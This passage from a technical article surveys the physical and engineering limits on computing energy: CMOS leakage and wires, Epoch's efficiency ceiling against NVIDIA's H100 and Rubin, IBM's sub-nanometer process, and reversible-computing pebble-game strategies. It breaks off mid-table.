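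In their Purdue University lecture *Switching Energy in CMOS Logic*, Mukhopadhyay and Raychowdhury worked out how practical requirements raise this figure for transistors with 45-nanometer gates.

| Requirement added | Supply voltage | In units of kT/q |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a weakened signal | 36 millivolts | 1.4 |
| Withstand noise | 0.26 volts | 10 |
| Switch in 1 picosecond | 0.72 volts | 28 |
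| Allow for imperfect slope, short channels and manufacturing variation | 1.1 volts | 42 |

The speed requirement depends on leakage. In their design, the barrier in a switched-off transistor is only about 11 kT high, far below 58 kT, so electrons cross it constantly. This does not flip the bit, because the gate's other network is conducting and replaces the lost charge. But a small current flows from the supply to ground even while the gate is idle. Designers could keep a gate fast at a lower supply voltage by reducing the voltage at which its transistors turn on, but every 60-millivolt reduction multiplies the leakage by at least ten.

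Letting the gates slow down does not solve the problem either, because a slower gate leaks for longer during each operation. Suppose a clock cycle lasts about 30 gate delays and each gate goes through a full charge and discharge in one cycle out of ten. With a slope of 90 millivolts per decade, the average energy per gate per cycle is roughly

E = CV²(0.1 + 30 × 10^(−V/0.09))

with V in volts. The first term is switching and the second is leakage. Over the voltages at which the gates work, the total is lowest near 0.25 volts, about seven times the theoretical minimum. At 36 millivolts, leakage would use over 100 times as much energy as switching.

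Most processors run well above 0.25 volts because gates switch very slowly at that voltage. Mukhopadhyay and Raychowdhury found that running at such low voltages saves energy only if a gate may take more than about 100 picoseconds to switch, a hundred times their target. Leakage remains significant at higher voltages too. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts it at about 1 attojoule (10⁻¹⁸ joules) per transistor every 100 picoseconds, while switching a gate takes at least 100 attojoules. A transistor that sits idle for 10 nanoseconds therefore leaks about as much energy as the most efficient gate uses to switch.

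The 60-millivolt slope applies to switches whose electrons climb a thermal barrier. A different kind of switch might turn off more sharply. The conference talk *Will a New Milli-Volt Switch Replace the Transistor for Digital Applications?* (2008) raised that possibility, but ordinary processors still use transistors subject to that slope.

### Wires

A wire and its neighbors form a capacitor. If the wire has length L and height h, and the gap to the next wire is d, its capacitance is roughly εLh/d, where ε is the permittivity of the insulator between them. Shrinking h and d by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged, so the capacitance per unit length hardly falls from one generation of chips to the next. Wires between neighboring gates get shorter as the gates shrink, but wires that cross the chip stay the same length unless the chip gets smaller too.

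Mukhopadhyay and Raychowdhury give 100 femtofarads for a 400-micrometer wire, or 0.25 femtofarads per micrometer. At 0.7 volts, a 1-centimeter wire with that capacitance stores about 600 femtojoules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* lists the same energy for sending one bit across a chip, which is four times what it lists for a 16-bit floating-point operation.

Zhirnov and colleagues compared the energy that industry roadmaps gave for switching one transistor with the average obtained by dividing a processor's power among its transistors. The two figures were close for Intel's Pentium of 1994, at 123 and 130 femtojoules. For a Core i7 of 2011, they were 0.03 and 0.10 femtojoules. Transistor switching had fallen to about 20–30% of the total in chips of that era, and the researchers attribute the growth in the remaining share to wires and leakage. Their averages assume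 that a quarter of the transistors switch in each cycle. If fewer do, transistor switching accounts for an even smaller share.

Memory has even longer wires. Storing a bit in a DRAM cell takes about 10 femtojoules, but Zhirnov and colleagues report that reading one takes thousands of times as much, 32 to 56 picojoules in several DRAM systems.

Much of the energy used by wires is due to the voltage that transistors require, not the need to overcome thermal noise. The noise voltage on a capacitor is √(kT/C), so a long wire, with its large capacitance, has little noise. For the 1-centimeter wire, the noise is about 0.04 millivolts, and a signal of 1 millivolt would be enough to limit errors to one in 10²⁵. The wire carries 0.7 volts because the transistors at its ends require it, and this multiplies its energy by nearly 500,000.

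### Zhirnov and Cavin's tiles

The 2014 model by Zhirnov and colleagues adds up the energy of one abrupt switch. Lowering the barrier takes an energy equal to its height, restoring it takes the same amount, and the electron needs a similar amount to move across. The total is 3 kT for a barrier of about kT, but over 170 kT for a single electron with the 58 kT barrier from the reliability example. A gate that controls four others must also send at least one electron to each.

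In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Zhirnov and Cavin (2012) accounted for short wires by dividing the densest possible chip into square tiles, each as wide as the smallest feature. A switch takes up three tiles and its wiring another six. They assumed that switches and wires use nearly the same energy per tile at this limit of miniaturization, which brings the energy per bit to 4.5 times that of the switch alone. They drew on a longer treatment by Cavin, Lugli and Zhirnov (2012), *Science and Engineering Beyond Moore's Law*.

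This equality is an approximation for very short wires. It is based on the number of electrons a wire must hold so that each of about four receiving gates has a better than even chance of getting one. Holding that many electrons happens to take about one switch's worth of energy per tile, or a little less.

The approximation does not extend to long wires. If each 5-nanometer tile required kT, sending a bit along 1 centimeter would take at least 2 million kT, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. For a wire of that length, Zhirnov and colleagues use the capacitance formula with a voltage of kT/q, about 26 millivolts, and get roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules, some 80 times less. Even that is not a strict minimum, since a quiet wire could use a lower voltage. When a metal wire carries a signal, the electrons already in it all shift slightly, so none has to hop from tile to tile along its length. The energy is in the electric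 field around them. This matters for Cannell's argument, which applies the energy per tile to long wires, including the brain's.

### From one transistor to a useful operation

The smallest transistor on a chip is too weak to drive a real circuit quickly. Frank (2019), in *Why reversible computing is the only way forward for general digital computing*, listed what practical logic adds:

| Source of extra energy | Factor |
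|---|---|
| Transistors wider than the minimum | 10–20 |
| Unwanted capacitance within the transistors | 2 |
| Two transistors on each input of a gate | 2 |
| Each output driving several gates | 3 |
| Wires | 2 |

Multiplied together, these come to between 240 and 480. The industry's 2015 roadmap implied a larger factor, 375 to 600, between the smallest possible gate and a working circuit. The factor depends on the starting point. The roadmap assumed that the smallest gates would approach 2 electronvolts, whereas Frank and Edwards give 31 electronvolts for chips in 2022. The loaded signal projected for 2030 is only about 40 times that 2022 figure.

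Mukhopadhyay and Raychowdhury's older chip shows the same growth. A small inverter on its own used 33,000 kT per switch, because its capacitance held about 800 electrons at 42 kT each. Driving four other gates through short wires raised this to 220,000 kT, and adding an average share of the chip's longer wires raised it to 1.2 million kT. The figures depend heavily on the design. Accepting ten times the leakage would have cut the inverter's energy to 23,000 kT, and a layout with fewer wires could have cut the 1.2 million kT to 230,000 kT.

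Arithmetic takes many gates. A standard circuit for adding three bits contains 28 transistors, and multiplying two n-bit numbers by the method taught in school takes about n² such adders. In 2005, Frank estimated that one 64-bit floating-point operation takes about 100,000 logic operations. A multiplication therefore discards many bits, and comparing its energy with a single kT ln 2 exaggerates the waste.

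### Physical laws and design choices

James Meindl, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, arranged the limits on chips in a hierarchy that runs from fundamental physics through materials, devices and circuits to whole systems, according to Semiconductor Digest. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* gives Meindl's fundamental minimum as 2 to 4 kT per switch. Each of the four causes includes a physical limit and something engineers can change.

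| Cause | Fixed by physics | Open to design |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | About kT ln(1/p) must be present | The error rate, and whether the circuit loses the energy |
| Voltage | 60 millivolts per decade for a thermal-barrier switch | The type of switch, its speed and its leakage |
| Wires | Capacitance rises with length | Length, insulation and signal voltage |
| Circuit overhead | kT ln 2 for each bit discarded | Transistor widths, connections and number of gates |

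Heat removal also limits how densely switches can be packed and how fast they can run. Zhirnov and colleagues calculated in 2003 that switches using only kT ln 2 each, packed as tightly and run as fast as their model allows, would release 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimeter, roughly a thousand times what the same area of the sun's surface emits. The best cooling they considered could remove about 1,000 watts per square centimeter from silicon, so a chip that dense would have to run thousands of times slower.

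## How much more efficient can ordinary chips become?

Published estimates of the remaining efficiency gain range from about twofold to about two hundredfold. The low estimates are based on what the chip industry expects to build by the late 2030s. The high estimate is for an ordinary chip whose wires, voltage and layout are close to what physics allows, whether or not anyone knows how to manufacture it.

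### The energy of one operation

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch made the high estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They calculated how little energy a chip could use for one operation on 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for much AI work. Their model has one term for transistors and one for wires:

E = Q N + C L W V²

Here Q is the heat from one transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. In the second term, C is the wire's capacitance per unit length, L is the average wire length, W is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the supply voltage. The ranges are wide, so the table also gives the geometric midpoint of each.

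| Input | Lowest | Highest | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per centimeter | 0.2 pF | 2 pF | 0.63 pF |
| Wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

The range for heat per switch comes from earlier estimates for irreversible switches, slightly widened. Its lower end, about 7 kT, is too optimistic for ordinary logic, because by the reliability formula a barrier that low would fail about once in 1,400 switches.

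Ho and colleagues based their estimate of the number of switches on a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. Its 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders contain 368 transistors in total. They rounded this down to 300 to allow for a tighter layout and assumed that a tenth of the transistors switch each time, which gives the lower figure of 30. For the upper figure of 3,000, they assumed ten times as many transistors, all of them switching. A real chip needs the extra transistors to direct the arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote, has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

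The wire lengths are also scaled from the H100. Its power consumption implies about 240 nanometers of wire per transistor, or five times the spacing between neighboring gates. According to the industry roadmap, that spacing should shrink from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037, and five times 38 gives the upper limit of 190 nanometers. The lower limit assumes a spacing of 2.5 nanometers, about five times the repeat distance of a silicon crystal. Tunneling makes it doubtful that a transistor that small could switch off.

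With every input at its midpoint, transistors and wires each use a little over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Together they allow 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each input at random from its range and calculates the total. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, lower than the midpoint result because the larger of the two energies dominates each total. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

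The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. To convert the 4-bit ceiling to 16-bit operations, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, so the ceiling is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. The one-standard-deviation range is about 40 to 1,000 times. Dividing the 4-bit ceiling directly by the H100's 16-bit efficiency would give a misleading factor of 3,300.

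### Where the model is weakest

The published paper contains two numerical errors. It gives kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is the value of kT. This doesn't affect the result, because the range for heat per switch comes from other estimates. The paper also gives the range for wires alone as 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, which comes from multiplying by V where the formula has V². The correct range is 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The simulation appears to have used V², since using V would have roughly halved the final estimate.

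Memory is a more serious problem. The wire term covers only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, while the H100's 700 watts also supply its memory and everything else on the module. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from main memory, so a 4-bit number takes 20 picojoules. At their ceiling, an arithmetic operation would take 0.2 femtojoules, so the chip would have to use each number it fetched about 94,000 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as the fetch. A 207-fold gain in arithmetic would bring a much smaller gain for the whole chip unless memory improved too.

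The model also omits leakage. Ho and colleagues justify this with measurements of modern transistors, which suggest that a chip with 80 billion of them, as in the H100, would leak only about 0.01 watts. But at the model's midpoint of 0.24 volts, gates would either be very slow or leak much more, and the researchers leave low-voltage leakage for further work. If the voltage is fixed at 0.5 volts, which some engineers consider the practical minimum, and the other inputs are at their midpoints, the ceiling falls by a factor of 2.6.

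All these omissions make the ceiling too high, but the paper's definition of a CMOS processor could make it too low for the question Cannell raised. Like Cannell, Ho and colleagues exclude reversible and adiabatic designs, but they also exclude analog circuits, optical connections, carbon nanotube wires and chips that compute inside their memory. Cannell's "non-exotic" class includes brains and neuromorphic chips, so an irreversible machine could exceed this ceiling and still count as ordinary by his definition.

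### What the industry expects to build

The low estimates come mainly from Michael Frank. In *Industry perspective*, Frank and Edwards (2025) interpret the industry's public roadmaps as projecting only about a twofold improvement in gate-level efficiency over the next dozen years. Koomey's law, even after its slowdown, would give a factor of about 25 over the same period.

Frank works for Vaire Computing, which is developing adiabatic reversible chips and benefits if customers believe that ordinary chips can't become much more efficient. The article presents reversible chips of this kind as the way forward. However, Frank gave the same factor of two before joining Vaire, in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (2022), for the 15 years up to 2037. The underlying numbers come from the chip industry.

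According to those slides, switching one transistor channel in 2037 will move only about 14 electrons and take about 80 kT, not far above the 58 kT that a reliable abrupt switch needs. In their 2023 talk, Frank and Edwards said that a whole gate with its wiring takes 30 to 40 times as much. They estimated that ordinary gates could improve about eightfold before thermal noise became a problem, with a factor of two coming from the roadmap and perhaps another factor of four beyond it. They rounded this to "only ~10×".

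The wire term in the Ho model shows why these figures are so far below 207. The table gives CLV² for a single wire, using present-day values, the roadmap's values for 2037 and the model's midpoints.

| | Today | Roadmap, 2037 | Model midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per centimeter | 2 pF | 2 pF | 0.63 pF |
| Wire length | 240 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 V | 0.6 V | 0.24 V |
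| Energy per wire | 24 aJ | 14 aJ | 0.18 aJ |
| Improvement | – | 1.7 times | About 130 times |

With the roadmap's inputs, the formula gives nearly the same factor of two that Frank gets from the roadmap. The two sides therefore agree on how energy depends on wires and voltage, but disagree on how far engineers can change them. Capacitance per centimeter has barely changed since 2007, and the roadmap projects no decline. The largest part of the model's gain, a factor of eight, comes from lower voltage, which also makes gates slower.

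Frank and Edwards found a similar effect in preliminary simulations. At the roadmap's standard voltages, ordinary chips improved by only about a factor of two between 2022 and 2037. With the best choice of voltage, ordinary gates did up to 25 times as much switching on the same power. This gain came at very low power per chip, where gates run slowly, so the same amount of computing would take many more chips. Their tenfold limit therefore applies to chips running at roughly present speeds.

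Specialization explains some of the remaining difference. A gate-level estimate holds the number of gates per operation fixed, while the Ho model allows for a chip with much less control circuitry than the H100. The factor of two is the better forecast of gate efficiency for the next decade, and the 207-fold figure is better read as a loose upper bound for CMOS arithmetic.

### A forecast from 2004

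Frank has been forecasting the end of these gains for more than 20 years. *Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2004) extended the trends in the industry roadmaps of 1997 to 2003 and gave dates for three successive limits. At the time, the smallest gates used about 50 attojoules per switch.

| Limit | Energy per switch | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage in ordinary transistors | About 5 aJ | 2008–2012 | The smallest gates reached it around 2022 |
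| Reliability, at 100 kT | 0.4 aJ | 2012–2019 | Gates were still 12 times above it in 2022 |
| Landauer limit | 0.003 aJ | 2019–2034 | Gates were about 1,700 times above it in 2022 |

Frank's dates were too early because he did not allow for how much progress would slow. The first tenfold reduction took about 18 years instead of four to eight, and the roadmap projects that a single transistor channel will not come near 100 kT until the 2030s. But Frank also suggested in 2004 that the practical limit for CMOS might be only one order of magnitude better than the chips of the day. That estimate has held up well, since gate energy has fallen about tenfold and the industry now expects little more.

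The talk also provides a check on the Ho model. Frank calculated that a machine with gates at a reliability limit of 62 kT, using 100,000 gate operations for each 64-bit calculation, could perform about 4 × 10¹³ calculations per joule. The Ho ceiling, converted to 64 bits by the same square rule, is 1.8 × 10¹³. The two figures are within about a factor of two of each other, which suggests that a chip at the Ho ceiling would waste hardly any energy beyond what reliability requires. In 2022 the Frontier supercomputer performed 5.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations per joule, about 350 times fewer than the Ho ceiling.

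### NVIDIA's chips in 2026

NVIDIA lists speeds of 50 and 35 quadrillion operations per second for 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin, its current AI chip. The higher figure counts calculations that the chip skips because the numbers are zero, so only the lower, "dense" figure is comparable with the Ho ceiling. The dense speed at 16 bits is 4 quadrillion operations per second.

The efficiency depends on which equipment one includes. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives the chip's maximum power as 2,300 watts. NVIDIA's documents give power for larger systems, including an eight-chip server (*DGX Rubin NVL8*) and a rack of 72 chips, listed at 227 kilowatts at the highest setting. The gaps below are measured against 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits and 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits.

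| Equipment | 4-bit operations per joule | Gap | 16-bit operations per joule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip, 700 W | – | – | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 |
| Rubin chip, 2,300 W | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310 | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170 |
| Eight-chip server, 24 kW | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 400 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 220 |
| 72-chip rack, 227 kW | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 420 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 230 |
| Data center with 40,000 chips, 100 MW | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 340 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 180 |

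The data center looks more efficient than the rack because NVIDIA assumes software that shares power among chips, which rarely all need their maximum power at once. Multiplying one chip's top speed by 40,000 therefore overstates the result.

At 16 bits, Rubin is only 23% more efficient than the H100, and the gap has narrowed from 207 to 170. Most of the progress has come from shorter numbers. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so it handles 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, at about 2.8 × 10¹² operations per joule. Rubin is more than five times as efficient at 4 bits. Its gap is still wider at 4 bits than at 16, because it is only about 9 times as fast at 4 bits, and under the square rule it would be 16 times as fast.

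Chu and colleagues describe this as a deliberate choice. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell, the previous generation, at 4 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16, while maximum power has risen from between 1,000 and 1,400 watts to 2,300. At full power, 16-bit efficiency has therefore stayed level or fallen. Efficiency at 64 bits has fallen further. NVIDIA lists 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the H100, while Rubin's standard 64-bit circuits perform 33 trillion in a chip that uses more than three times the power. Software can partly compensate by building 64-bit matrix multiplications out of lower-precision ones, and NVIDIA lists 200 trillion operations per second for this method.

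Designers cannot shorten numbers many more times. They have already gone from 16 bits to 4, and two more halvings would leave only 1 bit.

The average energy a chip uses per transistor per clock cycle is a rough measure of progress in the transistors themselves. For the H100, 700 watts divided among 80 billion transistors at 1.83 gigahertz gives 4.8 attojoules. Rubin, with 336 billion transistors at 2.38 gigahertz, uses 2.9 attojoules. Efficiency by this measure therefore improved about 1.7 times in four years, or a doubling every five and a half years. This is faster than the roadmap's factor of two in a dozen years, though changes in how many transistors are active at once could account for some of the improvement.

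### Gains above the level of the gate

AI work has become more efficient much faster than arithmetic has. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports NVIDIA's own measurements of AI coding agents. Rubin systems produced up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as systems with Blackwell Ultra, the last version of the previous generation. Rubin's dense 4-bit arithmetic is only about 1.4 times as efficient as Blackwell Ultra's.

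The rest came from wasting less of the arithmetic capacity. An AI model that generates text one piece at a time spends much of its time waiting for data, and an idle chip still uses power. NVIDIA describes several changes that reduce the waiting:

- Memory delivers data 2.8 times as fast.
- Each matrix step handles twice as much data, so a calculation takes fewer steps.
- Chips can exchange results while still computing, with less time spent on coordination.
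- The chip drops near-irrelevant values when a model compares parts of a long text, which saves both arithmetic and data movement.

The gain depends heavily on the task. For a different model and workload, NVIDIA reports up to 10 times the output per megawatt of the first Blackwell systems. These gains end once a chip no longer spends any time waiting. But the Ho ceiling applies only to operations per joule, so it does not limit how much useful work a program gets from each operation.

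AI systems have begun to find such improvements in general-purpose processors. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (November 2026) presents a processor that the company's AI systems designed, from the instruction set to the layout. The processor does 4.59 times as much work per watt as a modern conventional core on 25 programs, 15 of which the AI systems did not see until the final evaluation.

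Frostbite saves energy by running programs as interaction nets, graphs in which each step changes only two connected nodes and each value has exactly one owner. An ordinary processor lets any instruction read or change any part of memory, so it needs elaborate circuits to track which instructions depend on one another and to keep copies of the data consistent. Frostbite can instead carry out independent steps in any order and keep data in small memories close to where it is needed. In one example, placing five queens on a small chessboard took 3,183 steps, but the longest chain of dependent steps was only 262, so about 12 steps could run at once on average.

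Architect Labs announced a completed layout file, which a factory would need to make the chip, but not a fabricated chip. The core used for comparison has been manufactured. Several of the test programs were also 64 times smaller than in the standard benchmark, which suits a design with small local memories. The result still shows how much energy a conventional core uses for things other than the calculation. AI chips have less room for this kind of saving because they already share their control circuits among many arithmetic units.

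### The state of Moore's Law

Transistors are still shrinking, but more slowly than before. In June 2026, IBM (2026) announced the "0.7 nm" process, the first chip technology with a name below one nanometer. The design stacks transistors by bonding two silicon wafers together, and fits nearly 100 billion of them on a chip the size of a fingernail. That is almost twice the density of the "2 nm" chip IBM unveiled in 2021. At the pace of Moore's Law, density would have risen more than fivefold in those five years.

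IBM projects either 50% more speed or 70% greater energy efficiency than its 2 nm technology. Both figures are projections from research, and no single chip would achieve both gains (The Next Web, 2026). The efficiency figure is ambiguous. "70 percent greater energy efficiency" means 1.7 times as much work per joule, but IBM's *What is a nanostack* describes 70% less energy consumption, which would mean 3.3 times as much.

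According to IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip*, 1.4 nm and 1 nm generations will come between the two technologies, so the gain covers three steps. The smaller of the two figures works out to a 16% reduction in energy per step, a little better than the 11% that the 2020 roadmap expected. The larger works out to 33%, which would meet the roadmap's target of more than 30%. Either way, gates would improve by at most two to three times over many years, and the technology would reach production in 2031 at the earliest.

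IBM has so far demonstrated the structure and a working inverter. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that the technology is not yet ready for manufacturing and that its developers are still working on thermal noise. Lee also cites the MIT computer scientist Charles Leiserson, who thinks Moore's Law has been over since at least 2016 because each advance now takes longer than two years.

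By a looser count, the law still holds. Rubin has about four times as many transistors as the H100, which came out four years earlier, so the count has doubled about every two years. But NVIDIA achieved this partly by joining two large pieces of silicon in one package, and the number of transistors on each piece has only about doubled. Power use more than tripled over the same period.

Stacking transistors makes the heat problem worse, because density rises faster than efficiency. Frank and Edwards calculate from the 2022 roadmap that a given area of chip could do 14.6 times as much switching by 2037, but would give off about 8 times as much heat. A chip that now uses 700 watts would then need 5,600 watts. To keep the heat constant, designers would have to slow a 3.18-gigahertz processor to about 440 megahertz. The chip would then do only twice as much switching as a current one, because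 efficiency would only double.

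## What does it cost to compute without erasing?

A computer that never erases anything must store all its intermediate results. Landauer considered a machine that records every operation, but the record would soon fill the memory, and the machine would have to erase it before continuing. According to Quanta Magazine, Landauer concluded that reversible computing was a dead end. Uncomputation avoids this problem but requires extra steps and extra memory. Whether it saves energy depends on how much energy a reversible step uses compared with an erasure.

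### Compute, copy, uncompute

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, observed that the input and the program determine the whole record, so the machine can clear it by retracing its steps. Retracing would also turn the answer back into the input, so the machine must copy the answer first. The procedure has three stages:

1. Compute the answer and save every intermediate result.
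2. Copy the answer into blank memory, which is a reversible operation.
3. Run the first stage backward, which clears everything except the input and the copy.

Suppose a machine adds 3, 5 and 6 using two scratch cells, s and t, and an output cell.

| Operation | s | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 3 and 5 into s | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Add s and 6 into t | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| Copy t into the output | 8 | 14 | 14 |
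| Subtract s and 6 from t | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| Subtract 3 and 5 from s | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The machine has to clear t before s, because s determines what to subtract. The inputs stay in memory throughout, and they usually have to, since different inputs can give the same answer. If the answer determines the input, and a program exists to compute the input from the answer, a longer procedure with seven stages can clear the input as well.

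Bennett proved the result for Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. If an ordinary machine takes n steps and produces an answer of l symbols, the reversible one takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps. The factor of four in 4n arises because Bennett's machine splits each ordinary step in two, and retracing the computation doubles the number of steps again.

According to Quanta Magazine, this doubling makes the method impractical, but Bennett considered memory the main drawback. A calculation with a million steps needs a million squares of tape for its history, even if the calculation itself uses only 100.

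The 1973 paper already suggested a way to reduce the memory needed for the history. The machine can divide the calculation into segments, save its complete state at the end of each, and clear that segment's history before starting the next. With 100 segments of 10,000 steps, the history takes 10,000 squares and the saved states, at 100 squares each, take another 10,000, so the total falls from a million to 20,000. At the end, the machine clears the saved states by running the whole sequence backward, which means it performs every step twice forward and twice backward in all. In general, a calculation with n steps and a state of size s needs about 2√(ns) of temporary memory.

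### The pebble game

In 1989 Bennett applied the same idea repeatedly, dividing segments into smaller segments. Computer scientists describe the method as a game played on a line of squares. Each square represents a state in the calculation, and a pebble on it means the machine has that state in memory. The input is always available at the start of the line. The player may place or remove a pebble only if the previous square has one, because the machine needs the previous state to compute or uncompute the next one. The aim is to finish with a single pebble, on the last square.

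To reach square 4, the player can make these nine moves:

- Place 1, place 2 and remove 1, which leaves a pebble on 2.
- Place 3, place 4 and remove 3, which leaves pebbles on 2 and 4.
- Place 1, remove 2 and remove 1, which leaves a pebble on 4 alone.

Each line does the work of a two-square game. To double the distance at any scale, the player reaches the midpoint, continues to the end, and then repeats the first half in reverse to clear the midpoint. Each doubling therefore triples the number of moves. Ten doublings cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 segments in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 moves, about 58 times as many as going directly.

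Halving is the most economical choice for memory and the most expensive one for time. The player can instead divide each stretch into more than two parts. Thumann and Soloveichik give the general formula: with k parts at each of h levels, the method covers k^h segments in (2k − 1)^h moves and needs h(k − 1) + 1 pebbles. For 1,024 segments, this gives:

| Parts per level | Levels | Moves | Multiple of direct work | Saved states |
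|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 2,047 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 2 | 3,969 | 4 | 63 |
| 4 | 5 | 16,807 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 59,049 | 58 | 11 |

The top row shows plain uncomputation, and the second is close to the method Bennett suggested in 1973. Compared with that method, his 1989 method saves memory but takes more time, although Quanta Magazine describes it as saving time in exchange for slightly more memory.

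Knill (1995), in *An Analysis of Bennett's Pebble Game*, proved that P saved states can cover at most 2^(P−1) segments, so 1,024 segments need at least 11. He also found the fastest strategy for any number of saved states. Bennett's halving wastes a little time because it doesn't use the room for one more saved state on the way to the midpoint than in the later stages. Using that room reduces the work for 64 segments with seven saved states from 729 moves to 531. An eighth saved state reduces it to 369.

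### General bounds

Suppose an ordinary program takes T steps and uses S bits of memory. If the machine keeps halving the computation until each segment is very short, the number of moves grows as 3^(log₂ T), or about T^1.58, and the memory grows to about S log₂ T. A machine with S bits of memory can take at most 2^S steps before it repeats a state, so log₂ T is at most S and the memory is at most about S². Dividing into more parts at each level can bring the exponent of T arbitrarily close to 1, but uses more memory.

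Klaus-Jörn Lange, Pierre McKenzie and Alain Tapp showed that a reversible machine can also manage with almost no extra memory. Their machine keeps no history. To find its way back, it systematically explores the states that could have led to the current one, which can take exponential time. Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*, combined the two methods by playing the pebble game over long segments and crossing each segment with the low-memory search. With k levels of halving, the time is at most about

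S × 3^k × 2^(cT/2^k)

for some constant c, and the memory is proportional to kS. Intermediate values of k avoid both the exponential time of the search and the squared memory of Bennett's method.

Buhrman and colleagues left open whether a reversible program can keep both its time and memory close to those of the ordinary program. *Separations of reversible and irreversible space-time complexity classes*, posted on Michael Frank's website, conjectures that it cannot. The paper proves this for machines that can use a "black box" whose workings they cannot inspect, but not for machines without one.

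These bounds apply to methods that convert any program without using knowledge of what it does. A programmer who knows the algorithm can often do much better.

### Counting erased bits

Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, treated erasure as a resource to measure alongside time and memory. They define the energy of an operation as

log₂(number of possible inputs ÷ number of possible outputs)

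in bits. Reversible operations have as many possible outputs as inputs, so they are free. An AND gate costs log₂(4/2) = 1 bit. This is slightly less than the 1.19 bits of entropy it loses on random inputs, because the definition counts possibilities and ignores their probabilities. For numbers w bits long, adding b to a costs nothing if the machine keeps b. Overwriting one number with another costs w bits.

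A program must also return the machine to its initial state, apart from a copy of the output, and anything it erases in doing so uses energy. Demaine and colleagues showed that loops, conditional statements and function calls can all run without erasure, with time and memory growing by at most a constant factor.

They then studied algorithms that erase some bits but far fewer than usual, which they call semi-reversible. One finds the shortest route between every pair of V places on a map. It works in about log₂ V rounds, and each round produces a new table of V² distances. To fill in one entry, the algorithm compares V possible routes and keeps the shortest. An ordinary program may overwrite its best candidate after every comparison. The semi-reversible version saves the candidates, copies out the shortest, and uncomputes the rest, so it erases only one number per entry. For 1,000 places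 and ten rounds, leaving out constant factors, the three options are:

| Version | Distance tables in memory | Numbers erased |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10 billion |
| Semi-reversible | 1 | 10 million |
| Fully reversible | 10 | 0 |

The semi-reversible version avoids 99.9% of the erasures without a significant increase in memory. Eliminating the rest would take ten times as much memory.

By this measure, adding a reversible step can never increase the energy a program uses. But in a real machine running at finite speed, reversible steps also dissipate heat, and uncomputation adds more of these steps.

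### Charging for both kinds of step

In October 2026, Thumann and Soloveichik put a price on both. Their version of the pebble game has one additional move: the machine may erase any saved state except the final one, whether or not the previous state is in memory. Ming Li, John Tromp and Paul Vitányi had earlier used such erasures to save memory in *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games*, but they counted reversible moves only as time. Thumann and Soloveichik instead minimize total energy, which depends on the ratio

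λ = energy to erase one saved state ÷ energy of one reversible move

where a reversible move computes or uncomputes one saved state.

They proved that the best schedule for a long calculation repeats one pattern. The machine keeps a starting state, advances a block of B steps reversibly while clearing the intermediate states, and then erases the old starting state. The cost per step is (R + λ)/B, where R is the minimum number of reversible moves needed to cross the block. A longer block spreads the erasure over more steps but requires more recomputation. With room for four saved states, including the starting state, the block can be up to four steps long. The table gives the cost per step in units of one reversible move.

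| Block length B | Reversible moves R | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 8 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (erase every old state) | 1 | **1.5** | 3 | 9 | 51 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 26.5 |
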